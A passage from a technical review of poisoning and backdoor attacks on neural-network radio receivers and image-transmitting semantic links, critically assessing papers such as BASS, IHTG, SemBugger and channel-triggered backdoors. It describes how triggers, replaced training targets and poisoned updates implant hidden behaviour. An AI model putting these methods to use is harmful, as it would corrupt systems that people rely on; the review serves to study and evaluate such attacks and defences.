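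- A residual network has ten blocks of convolutional layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past each block.
- DeepSIC estimates the four overlapping signals separately. It uses its first estimates of three signals to improve its estimate of the fourth, and repeats this for three rounds with a small network for each signal in each round.
- Meta-DeepSIC has the same design but collects the pilots of five blocks and uses them to find starting parameters from which it can adapt quickly (meta-learning).

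### Designing the interference

The attacker wants interference that, after the receiver has trained on it, causes as many errors as possible on clean data. Written as an optimisation problem, this has two levels:

choose δ to maximise L(data; θ*), where θ* minimises L(pilots + δ; θ)

Here δ is the interference, L the cross-entropy loss and θ the receiver's parameters. The problem is hard to solve directly because testing each candidate δ requires retraining the receiver. The attacker also doesn't know what network the receiver uses.

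Wu and colleagues replace both unknowns with something simpler. The pilot pattern is fixed, so the attacker can listen to pilots and train a substitute network on them. The substitute has the same layout as the plain receiver, and its training set contains 5,000 pilots at each of eight SNRs from 2 to 16 dB. That makes 40,000 pilots, as many as the transmitter sends in 200 blocks. The attacker then looks for interference that makes the substitute misread the pilots:

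choose δ to maximise L(y + δ, s; φ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, y is the received pilot, s its correct symbol, φ the substitute's parameters and ε the limit on the interference. Evasion attacks usually use this method, and earlier research had found that inputs designed for evasion also work well as poison. A corrupted pilot carries one symbol but looks like another when it arrives, so the receiver learns to label signals that look like the second symbol as the first. It may then misread clean data that carry the second symbol.

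Corrupted pilots don't always cause harm. Suppose a transmitter sends only +1 or −1, and the interference moves every pilot 0.3 towards the other value. The receiver then trains on signals near +0.7 and −0.7. The best boundary between them is still zero, so the receiver decodes clean data as well as before. With 256 overlapping combinations and too few pilots, interference can more easily move the boundaries in the wrong direction.

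The power limit is uncertain. The paper sets ε at 0.3 and describes it as a limit on the total size of the interference across all the receiving antennas (the 2-norm), but the published algorithm limits each component to ±0.3. With four antennas and two real numbers for each, the algorithm's limit allows up to eight times as much energy. If the noise at each antenna is 14 dB below the power of one transmitted symbol, the interference has at most about half the energy of the noise under the 2-norm limit and at most about four and a half times the energy of the noise under the algorithm's limit.

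The simulation also gives the attacker more knowledge and control than over-the-air access would allow. It calculates a separate δ for every pilot from the values that arrive at the receiver's antennas, including their noise, which a real attacker would not know in time. Wu and colleagues also give their attacker a single antenna, whose signal reaches the four receiving antennas in proportions fixed by the channel. That attacker could choose only one complex value per pilot, but the algorithm chooses four independent ones. The results are therefore better read as an estimate of what well-designed interference could do than as a demonstration of what a single transmitter can do.

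### How far the errors rose

Wu and colleagues measure damage by the symbol error rate, the share of data symbols that the receiver gets wrong. They give the increase in decibels without defining the conversion. They also use decibels to compare results at a single SNR, so the figure is probably the ratio of the two error rates, in which case 3 dB means twice as many errors. The table shows the increases at an SNR of 15 dB, with percentages calculated from the decibels.

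| Channel | Residual network | Plain network | DeepSIC | Meta-DeepSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, changing | 0.68 dB (17%) | 0.43 dB (10%) | 1.40 dB (38%) | 2.00 dB (58%) |
| Nonlinear, changing | 1.13 dB (30%) | 0.71 dB (18%) | 2.74 dB (88%) | 3.09 dB (104%) |
| Linear, static | negligible | 0.06 dB (1%) | 1.05 dB (27%) | 1.07 dB (28%) |
| COST 2100 | 0.04 dB (1%) | 0.23 dB (5%) | 2.11 dB (63%) | 1.36 dB (37%) |

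The nonlinear channel imitates the distortion caused by imperfect hardware. COST 2100 is a standard channel model. In these tests, it changed little from one block to the next but a good deal over all 100 blocks. The attacker trained the substitute only on the changing linear channel, so the results for COST 2100 suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact type of channel.

The attack was weaker at lower SNR for both versions of DeepSIC. On the nonlinear channel, for example, it caused Meta-DeepSIC to make 39% more errors at 10 dB, compared with 104% more at 15 dB. This may be because noise already causes many errors at 10 dB, so the interference adds relatively few.

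Wu and colleagues describe the receivers on the nonlinear channel as close to failure, but a 104% rise in errors amounts to failure only if the receiver was already making many. The paper shows the error rates only as curves. The rise could be from one error in a thousand to about two, which ordinary error correction might handle, or from one in ten to about two in ten.

On the linear changing channel, poisoning raised the plain network's errors by the smallest proportion, although the attack should suit it best because it has the same layout as the substitute. Wu and colleagues report that it still had the most errors after poisoning, so it must have been the least accurate receiver to begin with. DeepSIC and Meta-DeepSIC, which are built quite differently from the substitute, lost much more of their accuracy. In these tests, how the target learns evidently matters more than how closely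 it matches the substitute.

Meta-learning helps a receiver follow a changing channel, but it made the receiver more sensitive to poisoning in most of the tests. On the linear changing channel, Meta-DeepSIC performed best of the four receivers without an attack, but worse than DeepSIC under attack. On the COST 2100 channel at 15 dB, however, the attack increased DeepSIC's errors more than Meta-DeepSIC's.

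### Two hundred pilots in every block

The attack corrupts every pilot, so it poisons 100% of the training examples in each block. But the attacker transmits only during the pilots, which make up 200 of 50,200 symbols, or 0.4%. Quoting only one of these percentages would misrepresent how much effort the attack takes.

Wu and colleagues found that raising the number of pilots from 200 to 1,000 reduced the effect of poisoning at 14 dB by 0.34 dB for the residual network, 0.74 dB for the plain network, 0.14 dB for DeepSIC and 0.34 dB for Meta-DeepSIC. The reduction for the plain network is larger than the whole effect reported for it at 10 or 15 dB, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. If the trend is real, it supports the overfitting explanation, because more pilots gave better protection even though the attacker could corrupt all of them. The drawback is that 1,000 pilots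 take up about 2% of the transmission.

The experiments did not compare the attack with ordinary jamming. Random noise of the same power, sent only during the pilots, would also worsen the receiver's training examples and need no substitute network. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the damage comes from the careful design of the interference.

Wu and colleagues also did not test how long the damage lasts once the interference stops. The receivers train again on every block, and 300 passes over clean pilots would probably undo much of it. Meta-DeepSIC might take longer to recover because poisoned pilots could stay in its five-block collection for several blocks. The 2019 cognitive radio retrained only occasionally, so its attacker could stop transmitting and the damage would remain. An attacker who corrupts pilots probably has to keep transmitting in every block, which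 makes the attack more like persistent interference than lasting corruption.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) examines when a system that keeps learning can be defended, treating attacker and defender as opponents in a game over a sequence of learning tasks. It proves that no defence succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of the tasks with noise of unlimited size. Defence may be possible if attacks are rare or if the noise in each is limited. If each block counts as a task, the pilot attack poisons every task but with limited noise, so the proof does not rule out a defence. However, the proof covers networks that learn with a penalty for moving too far from what they learned earlier, and the receivers in the simulation don't use one.

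### Networks that compress channel measurements

Pilots also provide the input for a kind of network that closely resembles an image link. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone only if it knows the channel between them. When the two directions of the link use different frequencies, the phone has to measure the channel from pilots and report it back. The measurements contain a lot of data, so researchers have trained an encoder to compress them on the phone and a decoder to rebuild them at the base station. After a mathematical transform, the measurements can be displayed as a greyscale picture.

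The usual measure of accuracy is the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which divides the squared error by the energy of the true channel. At 0 dB, the error has as much energy as the channel, and a decoder that always output zeros would do equally well.

In *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the attacker adds one fixed pattern to the compressed report on its way to the base station. With a thousandth of the report's power, the pattern raised the error by 8.94 dB (to about 8 times its normal level) in a network trained with noise at an SNR of 10 dB, and by 14.03 dB (about 25 times) in one trained at 20 dB. Random jamming at such low power had almost no effect. This is an evasion attack rather than poisoning because, although the attacker trains the pattern on 30,000 examples, the encoder and decoder stay fixed throughout.

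*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is closer to pilot poisoning. The attacker transmits during the pilots, so the phone measures the wrong channel. The phone compresses its measurement into 208 bits, and the base station may rebuild the wrong channel even if it receives every bit correctly.

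With 40% of the pilots' transmit energy, the interference raised the NMSE from −10.83 dB to 0.84 dB. The error went from 8% of the channel's energy to 121%, which is worse than estimating the channel as all zeros. Gaussian noise with the same transmit energy raised the NMSE only to −10.31 dB, or 9%. The estimated data rate fell by about a quarter under the designed interference and by less than 1% under the noise. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the interference's design. The evaluation of the attack on online receivers lacks this kind of comparison.

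Zhai and colleagues also model how the interference travels to the phone. Their attacker knows the general statistics of its own channel but not its current state, which is enough when there is a strong direct path, as in the test above. With scattered paths only, the same power brings the error to just −8.59 dB, or to 1.27 dB if the attacker knows the current channel. The attacker needs 32 antennas and full knowledge of both networks.

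This attack also targets a finished system, and contaminated pilots enter the training only as a defence. Zhai and colleagues retrained the encoder and decoder on a mixture of clean and contaminated pilots, with the true channel as the target, and then let the attacker redesign the interference for the new networks. Across six conditions, the error under attack was still 2.40 to 3.79 dB lower than without the defence, a reduction of 42% to 58%. Interference in the training inputs therefore made the networks more robust, as one would expect when the decoder's targets are correct.

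However, a phone in use doesn't have access to the true channel. If the networks kept learning from the phone's own measurements, interference during the pilots would corrupt both the input and the target, and the decoder would learn to reproduce the wrong channel. This might do little harm to results on clean measurements, for the same reason that adding a mark to a stored picture does little harm to other pictures, but an experiment would be needed to check.

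There appears to be no experiment so far on corrupting the training of channel feedback networks. In their review of earlier work, Zhai and colleagues mention attacks on the encoder's input, the link between encoder and decoder, and the reports themselves, but none that they describe as corrupting training. Someone may have published such an experiment elsewhere, but the current evidence on channel feedback concerns networks that had already been trained.

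### Training shared by many users

When many users train a network together, one of them can damage it for all the others.

The most common arrangement is federated learning. A server sends the current network to all participants. Each trains it on local data and returns an update, which is the change in the network's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts another round. The local data stay with their owners, which protects privacy but prevents the server from counting the labels, a check that would reveal the relabelled fours in the digit experiment.

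In data poisoning, a participant corrupts its local examples but otherwise follows the rules. Suppose eleven participants have equally many images of handwritten digits. Ten are honest, and a tenth of their images are fours. The eleventh has only fours and labels them all "nine". The combined data then contains as many mislabeled fours as correctly labeled ones, so a network trained on it would rate "four" and "nine" equally likely for every clean four. One participant in eleven is enough to cause this because all of the poison is concentrated on one class. Federated training only approximates training on combined data, so the exact balance could differ.

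The same participant would do much less general damage to a decoder. If all eleven participants had similar pictures and one replaced all of its own targets with the same fixed image, one target in eleven would be wrong. By the square law for corrupted targets, this would add about 0.0008 to the MSE for two pictures that differ as much as those in the earlier example, which is less than a twentieth of the digit link's own error.

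In model poisoning, the participant sends a false update directly. If there are N participants and the honest updates are small, the server's new parameters are roughly

θ + u/N

where θ stands for the old parameters and u for the false update. An attacker who wants the parameters to become θ′ can send u = N(θ′ − θ), which cancels the averaging. One participant among a thousand could then replace the entire network in a single round. The update would be a thousand times larger than the intended change, and a server that limits the size of updates would stop it. The share of dishonest participants is therefore a poor measure of model poisoning unless the server's limits are known too.

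A participant can also use clean-label poisoning. *Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes a version for connected devices in general, not for image links. The attacker adjusts the examples so that training on them pushes the network in the same direction as a malicious update would. The adjustments must also keep the poisoned network close to the shared one, so that its update doesn't stand out. The attacker waits until the shared network has almost finished learning, when honest updates mainly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and an unusual update is somewhat harder to notice.

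Semantic links give attackers more shared material to corrupt. Many designs use a knowledge base, a store of models and examples that gives the transmitter and receiver a common understanding. Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, list poisoning of this store among the threats during training, along with weaknesses in the server and leaks of private data through the updates. Guo and colleagues point out that the knowledge bases of many devices have to be updated together as new knowledge arrives. A poisoned entry could therefore spread to devices that never communicated with the attacker, although neither survey measured this.

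### A detector trained against a learning attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense for Task-Oriented Multi-User Semantic Communication*, by Peng, Xing and colleagues (2024), is about the poisoning of shared training on an image link. In their system, many devices jointly train one semantic decoder without sharing their local data. Dishonest participants train on poisoned examples and send the resulting updates.

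To build their defence, Peng and colleagues first look for the most effective way to carry out each type of poisoning attack, one that does more damage while avoiding detection. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. A second network then generates poisoned examples using the strategy the program has found. The researchers train a detector on these examples to identify poisoned samples and keep them out of the decoder's training.

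A common problem with detectors is that one trained on a few known attacks may fail as soon as the attacker changes a detail. This detector addresses the problem by training on attacks already adapted to avoid detection, but it can still miss a kind of attack that the program never tried.

In simulations with three image datasets and a noisy channel, the learned strategies reduced the decoder's accuracy more than the alternatives and escaped detection more often. With the detector in place, accuracy was higher than with five existing defences. The paper's abstract gives only rankings, without percentages or the share of participants who were dishonest or examples that were poisoned. The rankings support choosing this detector over the other five defences, but a network operator can't use them to work out how many dishonest users it would withstand.

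## 2024 to 2026: making the receiver output a chosen wrong image

The plus-sign attack on the digit link changed how the receiver classified a four but left the picture intact. In 2024, researchers began poisoning the training so that a trigger makes the receiver output an image the attacker has chosen.

A wrong image can mislead every person and program that later uses it, whereas a wrong label affects only one classifier's output. Wan and colleagues mention image classification, face recognition and object detection. They give the example of a hospital link that sends healthy scans correctly but hides a tumour in a transmitted scan. Replacing the classifier would not help, because the error is already in the image.

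### Replacing the picture that the decoder has to match

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications*, Zhou, Hu and Qian (2024) describe a backdoor attack on semantic symbols (BASS). "Semantic symbols" is their term for the data that the link sends and rebuilds, which in their experiments are pictures. The attacker adds a small square to some of the transmitter's training images and replaces the matching pictures at the receiver with one chosen picture, a handwritten five. The link therefore learns to turn any image with the square into the five, and after training the attacker can trigger this output by adding the square to a new image.

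The attacker needs access to the data at both ends, because altering a picture that is stored only once would change both the input and the target. Zhou and colleagues assume that the transmitter holds the inputs and the receiver holds the targets, so neither end can detect a mismatch, such as a photograph of a horse with a five as its target.

Training strongly favors learning the backdoor. Suppose that a share ε of the targets are the attacker's picture, and that the link ignores the square. By the averaging argument, its best output is a blend of the two pictures, with an average squared error of ε(1 − ε)D, where D is the mean squared difference between them. With D = 0.1, this error is about 0.001 at ε = 1% and 0.009 at ε = 10%. The links in the BASS experiments on photographs have a clean error of about 0.0025, so at 10% the error from ignoring the square is more than three times as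 large. In the digit experiment, leaving out the plus sign added only 0.0003 to the pixel error.

The encoder also has less to send, because it only has to signal that the square is present instead of describing the original image. The decoder can store the five in its parameters.

Zhou and colleagues trained links on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over SNRs from 1 to 13 dB. The table gives the PSNR for links that transmit one symbol for every eight image values. The "clean" PSNR is measured between ordinary images and their reconstructions, and the "attack" PSNR between the output for triggered images and the attacker's five.

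| Share of training images poisoned | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.3 dB | 29.5 dB | 25.9 dB | 13.8 dB |
| 10% | 27.5 dB | 26.6 dB | 25.7 dB | 30.0 dB |
| 20% | 27.5 dB | 26.1 dB | 24.3 dB | 31.0 dB |
| 30% | 26.9 dB | 26.2 dB | 24.1 dB | 31.7 dB |
| 40% | 25.7 dB | 26.8 dB | 23.3 dB | 33.1 dB |

At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the link reproduced the attacker's five images more accurately than ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the decoder had stored those five. At 1%, the attack mostly failed. The PSNR was 13.8 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of a fifth of the full range, and only 9.5 dB with twice as many symbols. These are averages over SNRs, so the attack may have partly worked at high SNR.

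The same 1% was enough on MNIST, or 600 images if the researchers used the whole training set. One likely reason is MNIST's dark background, which also made the *BadNets* trigger easy to learn, whereas photographs contain patches of many colours. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images, the attack worked on both collections. The minimum for CIFAR-10 in this experiment was therefore between 1% and 5%, or between 500 and 2,500 of its 50,000 training photographs.

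Small differences in these figures probably mean little. On MNIST, doubling the number of symbols made clean reconstruction worse at every poisoning rate, which is unexpected and contradicts the paper's summary. The paper also lists the same attack PSNR, 28.733 dB, at 30% and 40% poisoning for that setting. If each figure comes from a single training run, chance could easily explain a difference of a decibel or two.

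### Hiding repeated targets

BASS is easy to spot in the training data because the same image of a five appears hundreds or thousands of times among the receiver's targets. An owner can remove most of the poison with almost no effort by deleting the duplicates.

Later in 2024, the same researchers, Zhou, Hu and Qian, addressed this problem in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Semantic Symbols in Semantic Communications* by adding different random noise to each copy of the target, so that no two copies match. A network trained on squared error still learns the clean picture if the noise averages to zero, as denoising experiments by Lehtinen and colleagues showed.

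Their first version adds Gaussian noise and clips pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1. Clipping keeps the noise from averaging out, because a black pixel can only get brighter. Its average rises by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the link learns this grey haze as part of the target. The researchers did find visible noise in the attacked receiver's images, especially on MNIST.

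The second version limits the noise at each pixel to the distance from its value to the nearer end of the range. A pixel at 0.3 can change by at most 0.3 in either direction, so its average stays at 0.3 and the output is cleaner. But a fully black or white pixel can't change. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are fully black, so this version should disguise a digit much less than a photograph. The paper's distance test uses photographs from CIFAR-10 as targets.

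The test is also easy to pass. Zhou and colleagues count the poisoned targets as hidden if their most similar pair is less alike than the most similar pair of clean pictures, and both kinds of noise achieved this. An owner who looked for large groups of similar pictures might still find hundreds of noisy copies of one image.

The attack with disguised targets worked on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. At 1%, its plotted PSNR stays above 20 dB at every SNR, whereas BASS averaged 13.8 dB with the same photographs, compression, number of training passes and learning rate. The choice of target picture or ordinary variation between runs may explain the difference. In either case, 1% seems close to the threshold for these links, and the earlier BASS failure does not reliably establish a minimum poisoning rate.

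### Hiding the trigger

The second half of the paper replaces the visible square with a faint pattern over the whole image. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 0.02 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10, or about 5 and 10 grey levels out of 255. On a digit, its total energy is at most about 1/29 of the energy of the plus sign used in the earlier experiment.

A pattern this weak has to be tailored to the network. The attacker trains a clean copy of the link and searches for a pattern that makes the encoder's output for an ordinary image resemble its output for the target picture. In attacks on classifiers, such a pattern often works on the poisoned network too, because the poisoning only has to move an input across a decision boundary. Training the link to rebuild a different picture changes the network much more, so a pattern designed for the clean link no longer suits the poisoned one.

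Zhou and colleagues solve this with a method called iterative hidden trigger generation (IHTG). They poison the data with an initial pattern, train the link on that data for two passes, and then adjust the pattern to suit the partly trained link. They repeat this for 15 rounds and keep the pattern that worked best. They also use a smoothing filter to remove fine detail from the pattern, because that detail would stand out when an analyst examines the image's spatial frequencies.

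With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack worked on both collections, and the images with the trigger were hard to tell from clean ones by eye. Skipping the repetition weakened the attack, most clearly on CIFAR-10. An attacker using IHTG still needs only data access to poison the link, but must know the link's design well enough to train copies of it. The attacker must also add the pattern to images before transmission, for instance through malicious software that prepares them for the encoder.

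### An object that disappears

Xu, Chen and colleagues proposed the covert semantic backdoor attack (CSBA) for connected vehicles in 2024. It requires no added mark because, according to Wan and colleagues, the trigger is ordinary content of the scene, such as a road sign. Yang and colleagues explain that the link removes this object from the rebuilt picture. A car would then receive a plausible image of the street without the sign.

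The trigger is already in the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the image when the link is in use. The decoder learns to output the transmitted scene with one object missing. Most of each target image is therefore correct, and the decoder doesn't have to learn a fixed, unrelated picture.

Removing the sign would barely change pixel-based measures. If the sign covers 1% of the picture and differs from the background behind it by a mean squared difference of 0.1, removing it adds 0.001 to the MSE, which alone would still allow a PSNR of 30 dB. An owner who checked only the average PSNR could miss the loss of the sign, the one object that mattered to the driver.

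The averaging argument also suggests that the attacker can make the sign disappear only by removing it from the targets of nearly all the training pictures that contain it. If only half of those targets were altered, and nothing else distinguished their pictures from the rest, a decoder trained on squared error would output a half-transparent sign. If the sign is rare, the altered pictures may be a tiny share of the dataset. But this attack makes the link fail on every picture with the sign, so testing a few such pictures would expose the backdoor.

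### SemBugger and its four targets

BASS and IHTG each give the attacker one target picture. SemBugger, which Yang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026, lets the attacker choose among several by varying the strength of the trigger. The main experiments use four target pictures, chosen at random from the dataset.

The trigger comes from another neural network, the generator, which produces a faint pattern Δ for each image x. For target number k out of T, the transmitter sends

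x + (k/T) · Δ

With T = 4, the trigger pattern appears at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of full strength, and each strength leads to a different picture. The receiver therefore has to detect the trigger's strength as well as its presence. The weakest version has only a sixteenth of the full pattern's energy, so channel noise should hide it more easily. At an SNR of 5 dB, the weakest trigger had the lowest average success rate on all four datasets, but it trailed the full-strength trigger by only about half a percentage point to slightly over one.

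SemBugger requires training control. The attacker trains the generator and the link together with a loss that has four parts:

- The attack term is the squared error between the output for each trigger strength and the matching target picture.
- The clean-quality term is the usual squared error between an unaltered image and its reconstruction.
- The invisibility term penalises the generator when an image with the trigger differs too much from the original. It combines SSIM with two other similarity measures.
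- The separation term acts on the encoder's output. It penalises the link when the features of a clean image and a triggered image are closer than a set margin, and is zero once they are far enough apart.

The separation term helps the decoder distinguish triggered images from clean ones, which makes it less likely to blend the two outputs. Yang and colleagues credit this term with helping to preserve clean quality, but they did not measure its contribution. Their tests of individual settings varied the compression and the poisoning rate, but not the four loss terms.

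With SemBugger's trigger at full strength, the SSIM between a CIFAR-10 image and its poisoned version was 95.25%, compared with 80.52% for BASS and 95.98% for IHTG. SemBugger's trigger is therefore about as hard to see as IHTG's. The pattern covers the whole image, but on MNIST a random crop containing one sixteenth of it still gave a reported success rate of 91.10%.

### What a 20% poisoning rate means here

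In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues use a poisoning rate of 20%, so the attacker chooses 8,000 of the 40,000 training images from each dataset. The attacker makes four copies of each chosen image, each with the trigger at a different strength, for a total of 32,000 poisoned copies. The originals stay in the clean set, so training uses 72,000 images, about 44% of which are poisoned.

Even 44% may understate the influence of the poison. In the loss as the paper writes it, the attack term adds up the average errors at the four trigger strengths, while the clean-quality term is a single average. If both terms had equal weight, the poisoned images would count four times as much as the clean ones at any poisoning rate. The rate would then mainly determine how many different images the link is trained on with the trigger. An attacker who could only alter stored data would not get this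 extra weight.

The attack needed that variety. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it succeeded about 50% of the time at an SNR of 25 dB and about 30% of the time at 5 dB on all four datasets. Yang and colleagues call 5% an exceptionally low level of infection, but it still puts 8,000 poisoned copies in the training data. At a rate of 90%, where poisoned copies make up 78% of the training data, success at 5 dB rose to 97–98%. BASS worked at 5% with a visible square and a single target, which suggests that a faint trigger with four targets needs more examples, although the two papers measure success differently.

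### The comparison with earlier attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SemBugger with BASS, IHTG and SC Trojan, their name for the wrong-label attack by Sagduyu and colleagues, which they adapted to produce wrong pictures. They did not include CSBA. They tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures), CIFAR-10 and a selection from ImageNet.

They attacked five link designs on each dataset: a basic JSCC link, one that adds feedback from the receiver, one that can transmit only a fixed set of symbols, one that adjusts its compression to the image and the channel, and one trained to keep its features similar under noise. The table gives the range of success rates over the 20 combinations of dataset and design, and the average fall in the PSNR of clean images, calculated from the published values.

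| Attack | Success at 25 dB | Clean quality lost at 25 dB | Success at 5 dB | Clean quality lost at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC Trojan | 84.7–92.8% | 4.0 dB | 67.8–83.8% | 6.3 dB |
| BASS | 91.6–97.6% | 3.9 dB | 82.7–93.1% | 3.8 dB |
| IHTG | 91.7–97.9% | 2.9 dB | 83.7–91.6% | 3.7 dB |
| SemBugger | 99.9–100% | 1.4 dB | 94.1–98.0% | 1.5 dB |

On ImageNet with the basic JSCC link, SemBugger lowered clean quality from 34.93 to 34.18 dB at an SNR of 25 dB, with a reported success rate of 99.96%. The paper's text gives an average loss of 1.19 dB at that SNR, but the values in its table average 1.37 dB. IHTG reduced clean quality slightly less than SemBugger did in two of the 20 combinations.

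The attack was weaker when the link transmitted fewer symbols, as on the digit link. When Yang and colleagues reduced the compression ratio from 1/4 to 1/12 on the link with feedback, the attack's success rate at 25 dB fell from nearly 100% to between 88% and 93%, depending on the dataset and target. They also attached a classifier to links trained on MNIST. At 5 dB, the backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean digits by about 0.3 percentage points for four of the designs and 0.7 for the fifth.

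The earlier attacks may look worse in this comparison than in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues report that BASS reduced clean quality by 5.12 dB on CIFAR-10 with the basic link. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 20% reduced clean quality on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 dB. The links and channel conditions differed, so both figures may be correct, but the comparison depends heavily on how carefully each attack was adapted to the new links.

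Some of the published numbers also need explaining:

- In all 20 combinations, the PSNR of the clean link falls by a whole number of decibels between 25 and 5 dB. On MNIST with basic JSCC, for example, it falls from 36.47 to 21.47 dB. Separate measurements would almost never keep the same decimals every time. One possibility is that the 5 dB values come from subtracting round numbers from the 25 dB ones, in which case they are not independent measurements.
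- SemBugger's success rate at 25 dB rises by exactly 0.01 percentage points from each link design to the next, on every dataset. On MNIST the five values are 99.92%, 99.93%, 99.94%, 99.95% and 99.96%. With 10,000 test images, chance would normally scatter them more.
- The ImageNet selection supposedly has 10,000 images in each of five classes, but the same paper puts ImageNet's largest class at 3,170 images. Five classes could supply at most 15,850.

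The attack may still work, but small differences between link designs and the exact 5 dB figures deserve little weight until another group repeats the experiment.

### When an attack counts as a success

The attack success rate also depends on a rule for deciding whether the output is the attacker's picture. Yang and colleagues compute the SSIM between the output and the targets and count a success if the highest value reaches a threshold τ. To set the threshold, they send 1,000 clean images through the link, measure how similar the outputs are to a target, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those values. The paper gives the threshold as

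τ = μ − 3σ

This threshold is below the similarity that an ordinary clean output has to the target. For example, if clean outputs had an average SSIM of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold would be 0.04, and an ordinary output at 0.10 would count as a successful attack. If the values followed a bell curve, 99.87% of clean outputs would pass. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 90% of the 1,000 would pass whatever the shape of the distribution. Under this rule, a link with no backdoor could score about 99.9%, the same as SemBugger's reported rate at 25 dB.

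However, the paper reports success rates of 0% for the clean system, below 1% after a defence that adds noise to the inputs, and 30% to 50% at low poisoning levels. The printed rule can't produce these rates if the outputs resemble either clean reconstructions or the targets, so the researchers probably used another threshold. The simplest explanation is a misprint for μ + 3σ, which only about 0.13% of clean outputs would pass for any one target.

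With a plus sign, the results would at least show that the trigger makes the output more like a target than clean outputs normally are. But the threshold in the invented example would be only 0.16, far below the value of 1 for identical pictures. An output that blended the original with a faint copy of the target might pass, so a success rate of 99.9% would not mean that 99.9% of the outputs looked like the attacker's picture.

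Using the highest similarity across targets is also a problem because an attack counts as a success even if the attacker asks for the first target and the receiver outputs the third. The paper gives separate rates for each target, but if these use the same rule, they do not show that the trigger's strength selects the right picture, which is SemBugger's main advance over BASS. A table showing which target appeared at each strength would settle this.

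BASS has firmer evidence on this point, because Zhou and colleagues report the PSNR between the output and the chosen picture. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 30 dB. This means a typical pixel error of about eight grey levels out of 255, so the receiver did output the attacker's picture of a five.

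## 2025 and 2026: the radio channel as trigger

BASS, IHTG and SemBugger all require someone to alter the image before the encoder sends it. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to do this if the system strictly controls its inputs. Their attack, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the state of the radio channel as the trigger instead. The receiver shows the correct picture under normal conditions and the attacker's picture when the noise or fading changes in a particular way.

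### Training a decoder to respond to noise

Whoever runs the training can change the simulated channel between the encoder and the decoder. Wan and colleagues encode each batch of images as usual and then split the resulting signals into two groups. Most pass through the normal channel, and the decoder has to match the original images. The others pass through a second channel with much stronger noise, and for these the decoder has to match one fixed picture. Training reduces both errors together:

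L = α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(clean)

L(attack) is the MSE between the decoder's output and the attacker's picture when the signal has passed through the second channel. L(clean) is the usual error between the original image and its reconstruction. The weight α sets how much the attack loss counts. If the loss is a single average over the whole batch, as in the training procedure from the paper's first version, α equals the poisoning rate. A larger α would give each poisoned example more influence than a clean one.

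The encoder sends the same signal in both cases because it has no advance information about the channel. The decoder therefore has to detect the trigger without the encoder's help, which is easy. For a signal with a power of 1, the received power averages 1.1 per symbol at an SNR of 10 dB and 11 at −10 dB. Random variation changes that average by only about 4% over the 512 symbols that carry a small colour photograph in the main experiment.

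By the earlier formula for noisy triggers, a poisoning rate of 1% requires a likelihood ratio Λ of 99, so ln Λ must be about 4.6. If the image signal and the noise are both roughly Gaussian, ln Λ here is about 3,400. The decoder can almost always tell the two channels apart, so diluting the poison with clean examples should do little to hide the trigger.

Wan and colleagues trained links on CIFAR-10 with the trigger at −10 dB and the normal channel at 1, 5 or 10 dB. The table gives the range over those three normal channels.

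| Share of each batch poisoned | Attack success | Clean images, unpoisoned link | Clean images, poisoned link | Attacker's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99–100% | 41.8–43.8 dB | 42.1–44.8 dB | 42.3–43.6 dB |
| 5% | 100% | 41.8–43.8 dB | 41.6–44.5 dB | 48.6–49.6 dB |
| 10% | 100% | 42.0–43.8 dB | 41.9–45.8 dB | 50.4–51.0 dB |

The 50,000 training photographs fill about 390 batches of 128, with one batch used in each training step. At the 1% setting, every batch includes one poisoned example, so each pass through the data includes about 390. If the number of steps with poison matters most, as Souly and colleagues suspect for language models, putting one poisoned example in each batch is an efficient way to spread the poison.

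More photographs are involved, because the attack uses whichever image comes first in the batch. If the training program shuffles the data before each pass, the attack uses different images each time. After the first 40 passes, during which the learning rate rises, it would have used about 27% of the photographs at least once. The attacker has to alter only the simulated channel and the picture that the decoder has to match, not the photographs themselves.

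The success rate is less informative than the PSNR here. Wan and colleagues count an attack as successful when a classifier gives the decoder's output the same label as the attacker's picture. A decoder that always produces nearly the same picture will nearly always get the same label, so even a rough copy could score 100%. At 42.3 dB, the typical pixel error is about two grey levels out of 255, so the copy is very close. In the text, Wan and colleagues mistakenly write that the attacker's picture beat ordinary reconstructions by 17.92 dB at the lowest poisoning rate, but the differences in their table range from −1.20 to +0.21 dB.

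### Doubts about the published picture quality

Wan and colleagues' PSNR values for ordinary photographs are surprisingly high. Their unpoisoned link reaches 43.79 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, with 512 symbols per photograph. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission with Entropy-Aware Adaptive Rate* (2023) reports 31.79 dB on CIFAR-10 at the same SNR with about 510 symbols, which means about 16 times the squared error.

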